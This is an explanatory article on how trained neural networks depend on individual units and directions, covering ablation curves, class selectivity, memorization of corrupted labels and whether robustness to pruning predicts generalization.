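# Reliance on single directions in trained neural networks and its link to generalization

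## Units, directions, ablation and class selectivity

A trained neural network relies on single directions to the extent that its accuracy depends on individual units or on individual combinations of units. Researchers measure this reliance by switching off some of the network's units and counting how many inputs it still classifies correctly. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018), the DeepMind paper that gave the subject its present form, reported that networks that had memorized their training labels lost accuracy sooner as units were switched off than networks that had learned patterns that transfer to new data. Most of the experiments concern image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck".

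### Activation space and its directions

A neural network is a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, called activations. In a fully connected layer, each neuron produces one activation. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind for images, a small filter slides across the picture and produces a grid of activations, called a feature map, that shows where the filter's pattern occurs. Morcos and colleagues count each neuron in a fully connected layer and each feature map in a convolutional layer as one unit. Their convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 512 units in each of its last three layers.

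A fully connected layer with n units gives n numbers per input, so each input corresponds to a point in an n-dimensional activation space with one axis per unit. A single direction is either one of those axes or a fixed linear combination of them. If a layer of three units has the activations h = (2, 0, 5) on some image, removing the third unit gives (2, 0, 0). The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 is an equal mixture of the first two units. The activation along it is v·h = √2, and subtracting (v·h)v = (1, 1, 0) removes it, leaving (1, −1, 5). This sets the sum of the first two units to zero without changing their difference.

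Nearly all the experiments on generalization and class selectivity remove units, which are directions aligned with the axes of activation space. Morcos and colleagues tested other directions only indirectly, by adding random noise to all the units at once. Work on interpreting large models has mostly focused on directions that don't align with single units. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, recount that early researchers treated the single neuron as the natural unit of study, then found that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by assigning them overlapping directions, which works as long as few features are active at a time.

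A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that tries to recover those directions. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a set of them on the Qwen3 language models, using the form

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

Here x is the layer's activation vector, σ is a nonlinear function that sets weak responses to zero, and f(x) is a much longer vector whose entries are mostly zero. Each column of W_dec is one learned direction. Training pushes the reconstruction x̂ towards x while penalizing the number of non-zero entries in f(x). The learned dictionaries for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the three models covered, have roughly 16,000 and 65,000 directions, with 80 or 160 active at a time on average.

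One can also ablate a learned direction. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), a study of networks that encode images, subtracts the direction's contribution (its current strength times its vector) from the layer's activations. This is milder than the projection in the three-unit example because learned directions overlap, and the subtraction leaves in place whatever the others add along the same line.

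Individual units are still useful for analysis alongside learned directions. Reconstructing a network's activity from learned directions loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million directions into GPT-4 degraded its predictions to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in the language model Llama 3.1 8B were enough to account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs, a set as compact as the one they obtained from sparse autoencoders. They hypothesize that the unit axes are special directions because a layer's nonlinearity, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, acts on each unit separately. This hypothesis is also relevant to older image networks.

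### Memorization and corrupted labels

A network generalizes when it performs well on data it was not trained on. The usual measure is generalization error, the difference between a network's error on its training set and its error on a separate test set. A memorizing network is the extreme case of poor generalization, because it fits its training labels without learning any rule that applies to new data. Ordinary datasets rarely produce a network that only memorizes, so experimenters create one by corrupting the labels.

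The method comes from *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016), which gave each CIFAR-10 training image a random label. Because these labels have nothing to do with the images' content, a network can fit the training set only by memorizing which image got which label. A small version of the Inception network still reached 100% training accuracy. It scored 9.78% on test images, where guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The same network trained in the same way on true labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels spread over 1,000 categories. The result challenged theories that explained generalization by limits on what a network can fit, because the network's size, architecture and training procedure were the same for true and random labels.

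Labels can also be partly corrupted. Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with probability p, by a class drawn uniformly at random. With ten classes, about one replacement in ten matches the original label, so p = 0.5 leaves about 55% of the labels correct. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of p, but test error rose steadily towards 90% as p increased. Morcos and colleagues instead shuffled a chosen fraction of the labels among the images, which kept the number of examples in each class unchanged.

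Until recently, few studies examined how memorizing networks respond to new images. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on the same random labels, each from different random initial weights. The copies eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, they became more confident during training but also disagreed more with one another. Among copies trained on true labels, disagreement stayed low on both sets.

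Attri and Guth also counted how often each image had to appear before training accuracy reached 95%. The count fell as the training set grew, towards a limit of about 35 presentations for random labels and 10 for true ones. A memorizing network therefore does not work like a lookup table, because extra unrelated images should not have helped if it stored each image independently. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) takes up a related possibility, that the inner layers of a memorizing network retain some ability to generalize which its output fails to use.

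### Ablation and the ablation area

Ablating a unit means fixing its activation at a constant, so that it no longer depends on the input. For a feature map, the experimenter fixes the whole grid of activations. The weights don't change.

The measured damage from ablating a unit depends on the constant its activation is fixed to. Zero is the simplest choice, and in CIFAR-10 networks Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly less damage than the unit's average activation over a dataset, so they used zero throughout. This is surprising, since the average keeps the next layer's input near its usual level. A plausible explanation is that a ReLU unit outputs exactly zero for many inputs and seldom outputs its average. Arora and colleagues use the average as their standard in language models and warn that zero may push a network into states it never enters in normal use. Damage figures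 from experiments with different constants are therefore hard to compare.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Selectivity considered harmful* that if two units hold the same information, ablating only one of them has little effect, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the information is unimportant. Cumulative ablation partly avoids this problem by removing more and more units until none are left. The cumulative ablation curve plots accuracy against the fraction of units removed. Morcos and colleagues repeat the process over several random orders so that the result doesn't depend on any one order. Other experimenters rank the units by some score and remove the highest or lowest first, as in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018). For networks trained on corrupted labels, the curve has to show training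 accuracy because test accuracy is poor even before ablation.

The ablation area condenses the curve into one number. Here are two invented networks on a ten-class task:

| Fraction of units ablated | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of network A | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy of network B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The area is the sum, over all steps, of the average of the two neighbouring accuracies times the width of the step. This gives 0.25 × (0.975 + 0.875 + 0.60 + 0.25) = 0.675 for network A and 0.25 × (0.75 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.10) ≈ 0.34 for network B. These areas can be compared directly because both networks start at an accuracy of 1 and the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. For a network that starts lower, one can divide the area by its starting accuracy. Network B has half the area, so it relies more strongly on single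 directions. The area cannot be zero, because even a network with every unit silenced is right one time in ten.

Leavitt and Morcos raise a further objection to ablation, which applies whatever order the units are removed in. Ablation shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that was trained with it, but not whether the network needed to develop such a unit in the first place. To study that question, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that raises or lowers selectivity.

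### Dropout and batch normalization

Dropout is one of two standard training techniques that recur in these experiments. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced it. Dropout sets a new random selection of units to zero for each training example. In the original version, each hidden unit is dropped with probability 0.5. At test time all units are present, and their outgoing weights are halved because twice as many are active. Current software usually does the scaling during training. PyTorch's *Dropout* module, for example, multiplies activations by 1/(1 − p) during training, where p is the probability of dropping a unit, and leaves them unchanged at test time. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) instead uses p for the probability of keeping a unit.

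Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalization in *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, it subtracts the mean of each unit's values over the current mini-batch (the small group of examples the network processes together), divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. A feature map gets one mean and one variance for all its positions. At test time, fixed estimates from the training data replace the mini-batch statistics, so the step becomes a constant linear rescaling of each unit. These estimates describe the intact network and do not change when an experimenter removes units.

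### Two measures of what a unit responds to

Some units respond mainly to one class. Morcos and colleagues score this tendency with an index adapted from neuroscience. Run the test set through the network and record the unit's activation after the nonlinearity, averaging over the grid if the unit is a feature map. Then average within each class. If m_max is the largest of these class averages and m_rest is the mean over all the other classes, the class selectivity index is

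$$\frac{m_{max} - m_{rest}}{m_{max} + m_{rest}}$$

ReLU activations are never negative, so the index ranges from 0, for a unit with the same average response to every class, to 1, for a unit that responds to only one class. A dead unit, which never responds, would give zero divided by zero, so Leavitt and Morcos add 10⁻⁷ to the denominator, which makes the unit's index 0.

Mutual information measures something else: the number of bits that the unit's activation A gives about the class C of the input. In symbols it is

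$$I(A;C) = H(C) - H(C \mid A)$$

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the class before one sees the activation and H(C | A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Real activations vary continuously, and a common way to estimate the quantity is to sort them into bins first.

With ten equally likely classes, the class entropy is H(C) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. A unit that outputs 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has a class selectivity index of (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1. It is active a tenth of the time, which leaves no uncertainty about the class. The rest of the time, nine classes are still possible, and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 3.17 ≈ 2.85 bits, so the unit's output provides about 0.47 bits of information about the class.

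A second unit outputs 1 for five of the classes and 0 for the other five. Its largest class average is 1, four of the remaining nine averages are also 1, and m_rest is therefore 4/9. The index comes to (5/9)/(13/9) = 5/13, or about 0.38. Yet whether the unit is on or off, it narrows ten candidates to five, which is exactly 1 bit. By the selectivity index the cat unit ranks far higher, and by mutual information it ranks lower. The same arithmetic for other on-off units gives:

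| Classes for which the unit is active | Selectivity index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.47 |

The unit in the last row is the reverse of the cat unit, silent for cats and active for everything else. It is just as informative, but its index is close to zero. The index also does not measure how reliably a unit responds. A unit that fires for one cat picture in a hundred, and for no other picture, still has the maximum index of 1 while carrying about 0.003 bits. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that the index is an imperfect measure of information, and they repeated their selectivity experiments with mutual information.

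The class selectivity index picks out the units that people find easiest to interpret, which had drawn much of the attention. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, call them "cat neurons" and contrast them with the confusing majority, which respond to a burger, a giraffe and a plane with no obvious pattern. Ablation can test whether reliance on few directions is associated with poor generalization, and whether class-selective units matter more to a network's accuracy than the confusing ones.

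## Ablating networks trained on true and on random labels

In their central experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained the same network several times on the same images, each time with a different fraction of the labels shuffled. They then removed units in random order and recorded how training accuracy fell. They ran the comparison on three networks of very different sizes:

| Network | Images | Units removed | Length of training |
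|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, two hidden layers | MNIST | All units in both hidden layers (512 each) | 640 epochs |
| Convolutional, 11 layers | CIFAR-10 | Feature maps in the last three layers (512 each) | 100 epochs |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Feature maps in the last three layers | 200,000 steps |

MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with shortcut connections that carry the input of each block of layers past it. On ImageNet, a prediction counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. The experimenters repeated each removal in ten random orders.

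The curves show training accuracy, the only measure on which all the networks start out about equal, close to 1. After ablation, a network trained on true labels can still classify a training image correctly because the image resembles others of its class, whereas a network trained on random labels can rely only on having memorized that image. The experiment therefore compares how well a learned rule and a set of memorized examples withstand the same ablation.

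In all three cases, the networks trained on corrupted labels lost accuracy sooner. But some networks trained with more corrupted labels kept their accuracy longer than networks trained with fewer, so the test showed whether labels were corrupted more reliably than how many were.

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, repeated the random removal on CIFAR-10 networks with the same layer sizes and confirmed that networks that memorize less are more robust to it. Their results also suggest one reason for the imperfect ordering. When they compressed the activations of one layer at a time, partly corrupted labels made the most difference in fairly late layers, but with fully random labels the whole pattern moved to earlier ones. Morcos and colleagues removed feature maps only from the last three layers of their convolutional networks, so they may have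 missed part of what a network trained on fully random labels stores in earlier layers.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) still gave a good reason to look at late layers. It compared groups of five CIFAR-10 networks trained on true or on random labels. The similarity between networks' early layers was about the same in both groups, probably because any image classifier needs features such as edge detectors. In the later layers, the similarity differed between the groups.

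### Zero or the average

Fixing a unit at a value it almost never takes would hurt nearly any network, whatever the unit contributed. Morcos and colleagues chose zero because fixing units at zero did less damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at their average activation, computed separately for each position in the feature map. Zero is also the usual choice in research on pruning, which shrinks trained networks by deleting parts of them.

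Fixing a unit at zero can disturb a network less than fixing it at its average. Suppose a ReLU unit outputs 5 on a fifth of inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average is 1. Fixing it at 0 preserves the correct output on four fifths of inputs, while fixing it at 1 makes every output wrong, even though the mean squared error is smaller (4 instead of 5).

By contrast, in transformers, the architecture behind current language models, setting a component's output to zero usually does more damage than replacing it with its average. Each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read, and a sudden zero can push that total outside its normal range. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both methods when cutting a model down to the parts that one task needs. The reduced model had to keep more components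 to perform well when the discarded ones were set to zero. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that an average preserves any information that is the same across the reference data and removes only the part of a component's output that varies.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of harm that ablation can do. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the rest of the network treat the input as a different one, or puts it into a state that never occurred in training. Only deletion shows how important the component was. To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least damage:

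$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big]$$

Here M(X) is the intact model's output on input X, M(X; a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and the loss 𝓛 measures how much the two outputs differ. Because a* is the same for every input, it carries no information about the input. Any extra loss from using a different constant must come from spoofing.

They tested this on GPT-2-small, an early language model, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, replacing its output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average. Most of these components' apparent importance therefore came from the ablation method.

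The same problem could affect the comparison between true and random labels. If units in memorizing networks are active more often or more strongly, setting them to zero disturbs the network more, and the curve would drop faster even if the information were no more concentrated. Repeating the experiment with averages and with optimized constants in place of zero would settle this. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ran a similar check on language models, repeating its main experiments with averages because zero is an arbitrary value for a component.

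### Noise and the directions that matter most

To test directions other than single units, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to every unit at once:

$$h_i' = h_i + s\,\sigma_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

where h_i is the activation of unit i, σ_i is its standard deviation over the training set, ε_i is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and s sets the strength of the noise. Scaling by σ_i stops the noise from swamping quiet units while barely touching loud ones. In ten runs each on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those trained on corrupted labels were substantially and consistently more sensitive.

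Along a direction v of length 1, this noise has variance s² Σ v_i²σ_i². The variance is above zero for nearly every direction, so the fragility of memorizing networks isn't limited to the unit axes. But the noise disturbs all directions together, so it cannot show that a network depends on any particular one.

The scaling also matches the noise to the signal only for single units. If two units each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their activations have variance 1.9 along the direction of their sum and 0.1 along the direction of their difference. Noise with s = 1 has variance 1 along both, which is about half the signal's variance along the sum and ten times the signal's variance along the difference. A network that stored labels in small differences between correlated units would do badly under such noise, even if it spread those labels over very many directions.

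Collins and colleagues removed chosen directions instead. They used two standard methods to find the directions that best summarize a layer's activity. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which activations vary most. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates the activations as sums of a few patterns that contain no negative numbers. Collins and colleagues subtracted the summary and passed on only what was left:

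$$A_{next} = \max\big((A - \tilde{A}_k)\,W,\; 0\big)$$

A holds the layer's activations, with one row per input, Ã_k is the approximation built from k directions, and W contains the next layer's weights.

They write that the networks without forced memorization were now the most vulnerable, and they contrast this with the claim that generalizing networks are robust to the loss of single directions. The heading in the plot's caption states the opposite, so the experiment needs to be repeated. However, a second test is consistent with the text. Removing the directions found by matrix factorization caused a dramatic drop in accuracy in VGG-19, an ImageNet network known for generalizing well.

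The two sets of results can both be right. Suppose a network that generalizes represents each class along a few strong directions, each an equal mixture of a hundred units. Removing 20 of those units at random weakens the signal along such a direction by about a fifth, while removing the direction itself eliminates the signal. Morcos and colleagues showed that generalizing networks better tolerate random noise and the loss of random units, not that they better tolerate the loss of every possible direction.

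### Two hundred networks trained on true labels

A network trained on shuffled labels can only memorize them. To test whether the same relationship holds in ordinary training, Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 with its true labels. The networks differed in their random initial weights, the order of their training data, and their learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The researchers varied the learning rate to get a wide range of generalization errors.

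The five networks with the lowest generalization error withstood ablation better than the five with the highest. To cover the whole range, Morcos and colleagues also plotted ablation area against generalization error for all 200 networks. Networks that generalized worse tended to have a smaller area. Because the points formed separate clusters instead of a smooth trend, Morcos and colleagues suggested that training may arrive at only a limited set of solutions.

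The clusters turned out to follow the learning rate. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio compared the networks by a quite different method, canonical correlation analysis. Given one layer from each of two networks, it looks for a weighted sum of units in the first layer and a weighted sum in the second that correlate as strongly as possible across a set of images. It then looks for the next such pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. They turned the correlations ρ_i into a distance,

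$$d = 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i\,\rho_i$$

in which the weights α_i add up to 1 and are larger for combinations that account for more of the layer's activity. Two layers that contain the same information in differently mixed form have a distance near zero.

They measured this distance at the eighth layer between every pair of 200 networks and found five groups, one of them far from the other four. The groups corresponded to the learning rates and almost perfectly matched the clusters in the earlier plot of ablation area against generalization error.

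Learning rate is therefore a confounder. If it affects both how well a network generalizes and how well it withstands ablation, the two will correlate across the whole set even if they are unrelated at a fixed learning rate. The differences between clusters amount to closer to five observations than to 200. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) provides evidence that learning rate has both effects. Larger learning rates improved accuracy on unbiased test data and made the networks easier to prune.

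The objection may not explain all of the relationship. Morcos and colleagues also mention a negative correlation between ablation area and generalization error within clusters, where differences in learning rate should have little effect, but they give no coefficient. Collins and colleagues trained 96 CIFAR-10 networks with various batch sizes, optimizers and amounts of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and found a correlation of −0.61 between the same two quantities. But those settings can confound the correlation in the same way. A cleaner test would be to train a few hundred networks with identical settings and vary only the random seed.

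The experiment with corrupted labels is the stronger evidence of the two, because the experimenters manipulated memorization directly. However, it concerns networks that nobody would train for practical use.

### The description-length argument

Why should memorizing make a network fragile? Morcos and colleagues offer what they call a rough intuition, based on description length, the number of bits in the shortest complete description of something. Picture two networks trained on a large dataset that has some underlying structure. One learns the structure, and the other memorizes the label of every example. The argument then runs:

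1. The memorizing network has the longer minimal description, because it cannot replace its list of labels with a rule.
2. It therefore uses more of its capacity.
3. By extension, it uses more single directions.
4. A direction chosen at random is then more likely to be one that the network uses, so disturbing it is more likely to do harm.

A footnote adds a condition, that the memorizing network uses a non-negligible fraction of its capacity.

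For random labels, the first step is sound. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in ten classes, so a random labelling takes about 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes, to store. The filters of the 11-layer network contain about 7.8 million weights, which gives roughly 0.02 bits per weight. This calculation does not show that a memorizing network must use a sizeable part of its capacity. Whether it does depends on what training produces.

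The condition in the footnote matters because removing units at random samples them. If half the units in a large layer hold something the network relies on, five random removals have only a 3% chance of missing all of those units. If a tenth do, the chance is 59%, and the curve would stay flat for longer.

*Frivolous Units* (Casper, Boix and colleagues, 2019) examined how networks use spare capacity by training image classifiers at a quarter to four times the standard width and counting two kinds of dispensable unit. Removing a prunable unit hardly changes the network's outputs, while a redundant unit's activity is a linear combination of other units' activity. In most of the networks, doubling the width more than doubled the number of each kind.

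This largely held even for random labels. Redundant units more than doubled in both designs that Casper and colleagues trained on random labels, and prunable units more than doubled in one of them, AlexNet. A wide memorizing network thus leaves much of its extra width idle or duplicated. Its apparent fragility relative to a generalizing network may therefore depend on the width of both, and Morcos and colleagues compared the two at one width per dataset.

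Later evidence on the third step is more favourable to the argument. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026) tracked the effective rank of weight matrices, a continuous measure of how many directions a matrix uses. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training set and only much later starts to get new examples right. In fully connected networks that grokked, the effective rank of the first layer fell by 10.5%, from 116.1 to 104.0. In those trained on random labels, it fell by 1.1%, from 115.0 to 113.7. The gap was wider in small transformers, where the effective rank of one weight matrix fell by about 60% in runs that grokked and by 15–23% in runs that memorized without generalizing.

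Memorizing networks seem to keep more directions, though some of the extra ones may be left over from the random initial weights and encode nothing about the labels. The random-label networks in this comparison also memorized imperfectly, ending at 84% training accuracy.

The fourth step is the weakest. It assumes that a network that uses more directions suffers more from losing any of them, but spreading a signal over many units can just as well make each one less important. A construction by Casper and colleagues shows that the number of units alone doesn't determine how much damage losing one does. Two identical copies replace a unit with activity u and an outgoing weight of 1. If the copies' outgoing weights are both ½, the output is still u, and losing one copy halves it. If the weights are 5 and −4, the output is also u, but losing the first copy leaves −4u and losing the second leaves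 5u.

The same thing can happen across a whole layer. Suppose 100 units each add one point to the correct label's lead over its nearest rival or subtract one point from it. With 60 units in favour and 40 against, the lead is 20. If each unit has an even chance of removal, the lead falls to 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and turns negative about 2% of the time. With 52 in favour and 48 against, the lead is 4, and removal reverses it about one time in three. Both cases use all 100 units, but in the second the lead is smaller compared with the contributions that cancel out.

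Memorizing networks may well have such narrow leads, because random labels generally take longer to fit than true ones. Morcos and colleagues trained all their CIFAR-10 networks for the same 100 epochs, so those with random labels would have had less time to widen their leads after reaching full accuracy. In that case, their curves would fall fast partly because they had fitted their labels more recently. Comparing networks with equal leads, or training the memorizing ones for longer, would distinguish between the two explanations.

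### Networks that memorize and generalize at once

A network trained on partly corrupted labels can both memorize and find structure, though the argument also assumes that it does only one or the other. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on modular addition (addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock) and gave a fraction of the training examples wrong answers. Even with 80% wrong answers, the networks learned the correct rule internally, but this wasn't visible in their outputs because they had to reproduce the wrong answers too. Liu and Lu recovered almost perfect test accuracy by keeping only the dominant frequency in each unit's weights. Selecting whole units helped much less, since the rule was spread across the layer and mixed with the memorized answers. A network with half its labels shuffled is therefore not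 simply halfway between memorizing and generalizing, which may be another reason why the 2018 ablation curves didn't line up with the fraction of corrupted labels.

Researchers can use grokking to follow one network from memorizing to generalizing while holding the learning rate and data constant. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, did this for a network with 256 hidden units trained on addition modulo 53. At several points in training, they silenced between 0 and 90% of the units at random and measured test accuracy. After 1,000 epochs, when the network was just beginning to generalize, removing even a small share of the units lowered its accuracy. After about 1,500 epochs, removing up to 20% made little difference, and accuracy didn't fall substantially until the share reached 50%.

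This agrees with the 2018 result, but Salah and Yevick measured test accuracy, which was near zero during the first 500 epochs whatever they removed. Their curves therefore don't show how robust the memorized answers were. Measuring training accuracy at the same points would come much closer to a replication.

Experiments on transformers give more mixed results. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two facts, such as who the crush of Adam's mentor is. They gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers, which the models memorized while still answering new questions correctly. The researchers then disabled the attention heads (the components that move information between words) that mattered most.

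In the two-fact task, disabling these heads severely damaged the answers to new questions and did less harm to the memorized wrong answers. In the addition task, disabling one pair of heads had the same effect, but disabling another pair harmed the memorized answers more. Du and colleagues conclude that the model draws each memorized answer from many inputs and intermediate results, so losing one source still leaves some support for the answer. The description-length argument would lead one to expect the opposite, since the memorized answers here use many directions and are mostly harder to disrupt. This result doesn't refute the 2018 finding, because Du and colleagues chose which heads to disable, and several of those heads carry steps of the reasoning.

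Random pruning of larger language models is a closer match to these ablation experiments. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) pruned attention heads from GPT-2-XL and two Pythia models, either at random or guided by performance on a language task, and counted how many training passages the models could still reproduce word for word. If memorized text were much more fragile than general language ability, random pruning should have erased it while leaving that ability largely intact. Random pruning did sometimes leave fewer memorized passages than guided pruning, but it also badly damaged general language ability. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, rose from 10.08 to 146.82 in GPT-2-XL and from about 7 to about 18 in the Pythia models. Guided pruning reduced memorization with much less damage, so in these models the choice of heads mattered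 more than any general fragility of memorized text.

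## Predicting test performance from robustness to removal

Calculating the ablation area requires only a trained network and its training data. If a larger area reliably correlated with better results on new data, developers could judge a network without setting aside labelled examples for testing, which would help most where labels are scarce. Morcos and colleagues tried this in two small experiments, one on when to stop training and one on choosing training settings.

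### Early stopping and the choice of settings

A network's training loss can keep falling after its loss on new data has started to rise. Early stopping ends training near that point, which normally takes held-out examples to find. Morcos and colleagues tracked the ablation area of a fully connected network as it trained on MNIST. The area began to fall when the training and test losses began to diverge, and its Spearman rank correlation with the test loss was −0.728.

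The paper is unclear about which network the correlation of −0.728 describes. The main text presents it as part of the MNIST experiment, and the training details list early stopping under MNIST, but the plot's caption names a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In either case, the points are successive stages of training. Neighbouring stages are almost the same network, so the plot has far fewer independent observations than points.

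For the second experiment, Morcos and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 96 combinations of learning rate and batch size, two networks per combination. The Spearman correlation between ablation area and test accuracy was 0.914. They then repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 settings at random and picked the one with the largest area:

| The chosen setting was among | Using the ablation area | Choosing at random |
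|---|---|---|
| the best 1 of 48 | 13% | 2% |
| the best 5 of 48 | 83% | 10% |
| the best 10 of 48 | 98% | 21% |

On average, the chosen network's test accuracy was 1 percentage point below the best available, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

A correlation of 0.914 may seem hard to square with finding the best setting only 13% of the time. Spearman's correlation depends on the difference d between each setting's two ranks:

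$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

For n = 48 and ρ = 0.914, the average squared difference in rank (d²) is 33, so a typical setting is about six places out of position. An error of that size hardly affects telling good settings from bad ones, but it can push the best setting out of first place. Which setting ranks best also depends partly on chance. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a measured accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, which can reorder settings that are nearly tied.

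Losing one point of accuracy is acceptable for many purposes, but a small held-out set might work as well. A set of 1,000 images, 2% of CIFAR-10's training set, gives a standard error of about 1.1 points at 85% accuracy. The sweep also varied the learning rate, which had confounded the earlier comparison of 200 networks. Morcos and colleagues call both experiments proofs of principle and say that harder datasets need testing.

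### Prunability

Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a related predictor on a more varied set of networks. They define prunability as the smallest fraction k of a network's weights that one can keep without raising the training loss L by more than a tolerance β:

$$k^* = \min\{\,k : L(w_k) \le (1+\beta)\,L(w)\,\}$$

Here w is the full set of weights, and w_k is the same set with all but a fraction k set to zero. Kuhn and colleagues set β to 0.1 and removed the smallest weights in one step, without retraining. A low value of the measure means the network is easy to prune, and they predicted that such networks would generalize well.

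Their motivation comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average test error of randomly altered copies of a network. For copies with randomly removed weights, the expected gap between test and training error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le \sqrt{\frac{\tfrac{k}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \log(m/\delta) + \log c}{2(m-1)}}$$

where m is the number of training examples, c is the number of candidate fractions tried, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Keeping fewer weights lowers the bound. But the bound also contains the squared size of the weights, so it doesn't imply that k alone puts networks in the right order. Kuhn and colleagues also acknowledge that it is too loose to guarantee anything for many large networks.

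The main evidence comes from 324 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, which differed in width, depth, dropout rate, weight decay, data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and shifting of the training images) and random initial weights. Kuhn and colleagues ranked the networks by each measure and by generalization gap, then compared the rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Prunability's correlation of 0.65 means that its ranking agreed with the ranking by generalization gap on about 82% of pairs.

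| Measure | All networks | Only dropout rate differs | Average over five hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prunability, smallest weights first | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Prunability, random weights | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Robustness to random weight changes | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Normalized margins | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Sum of training losses, sign reversed | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Frobenius norm (size of the weights) | −0.61 | −0.80 | −0.11 |

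The best predictor uses margins, the distances between training examples and the boundary where the network's answer would change. It has an advantage over the others because it is a regression on five statistics per layer, fitted to networks whose generalization gaps are already known. The best single margin statistic scored 0.63, about the same as prunability. The fraction of weights kept worked much better than the number kept, which had a correlation of only 0.04, because wider networks keep more weights but tend to generalize better.

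Most of prunability's success at predicting generalization seems to come from dropout. Its correlation with generalization was 0.16 among networks that differed only in width, 0.23 for depth, and practically zero for data augmentation and weight decay. Dropout trains a network to work with parts missing, so it could improve generalization and make pruning easier without either causing the other. Kuhn and colleagues also measured how much information prunability provides about the generalization gap once the hyperparameters are known. It was only 0.03, against 0.18 for margins, so they consider a direct causal link somewhat less likely.

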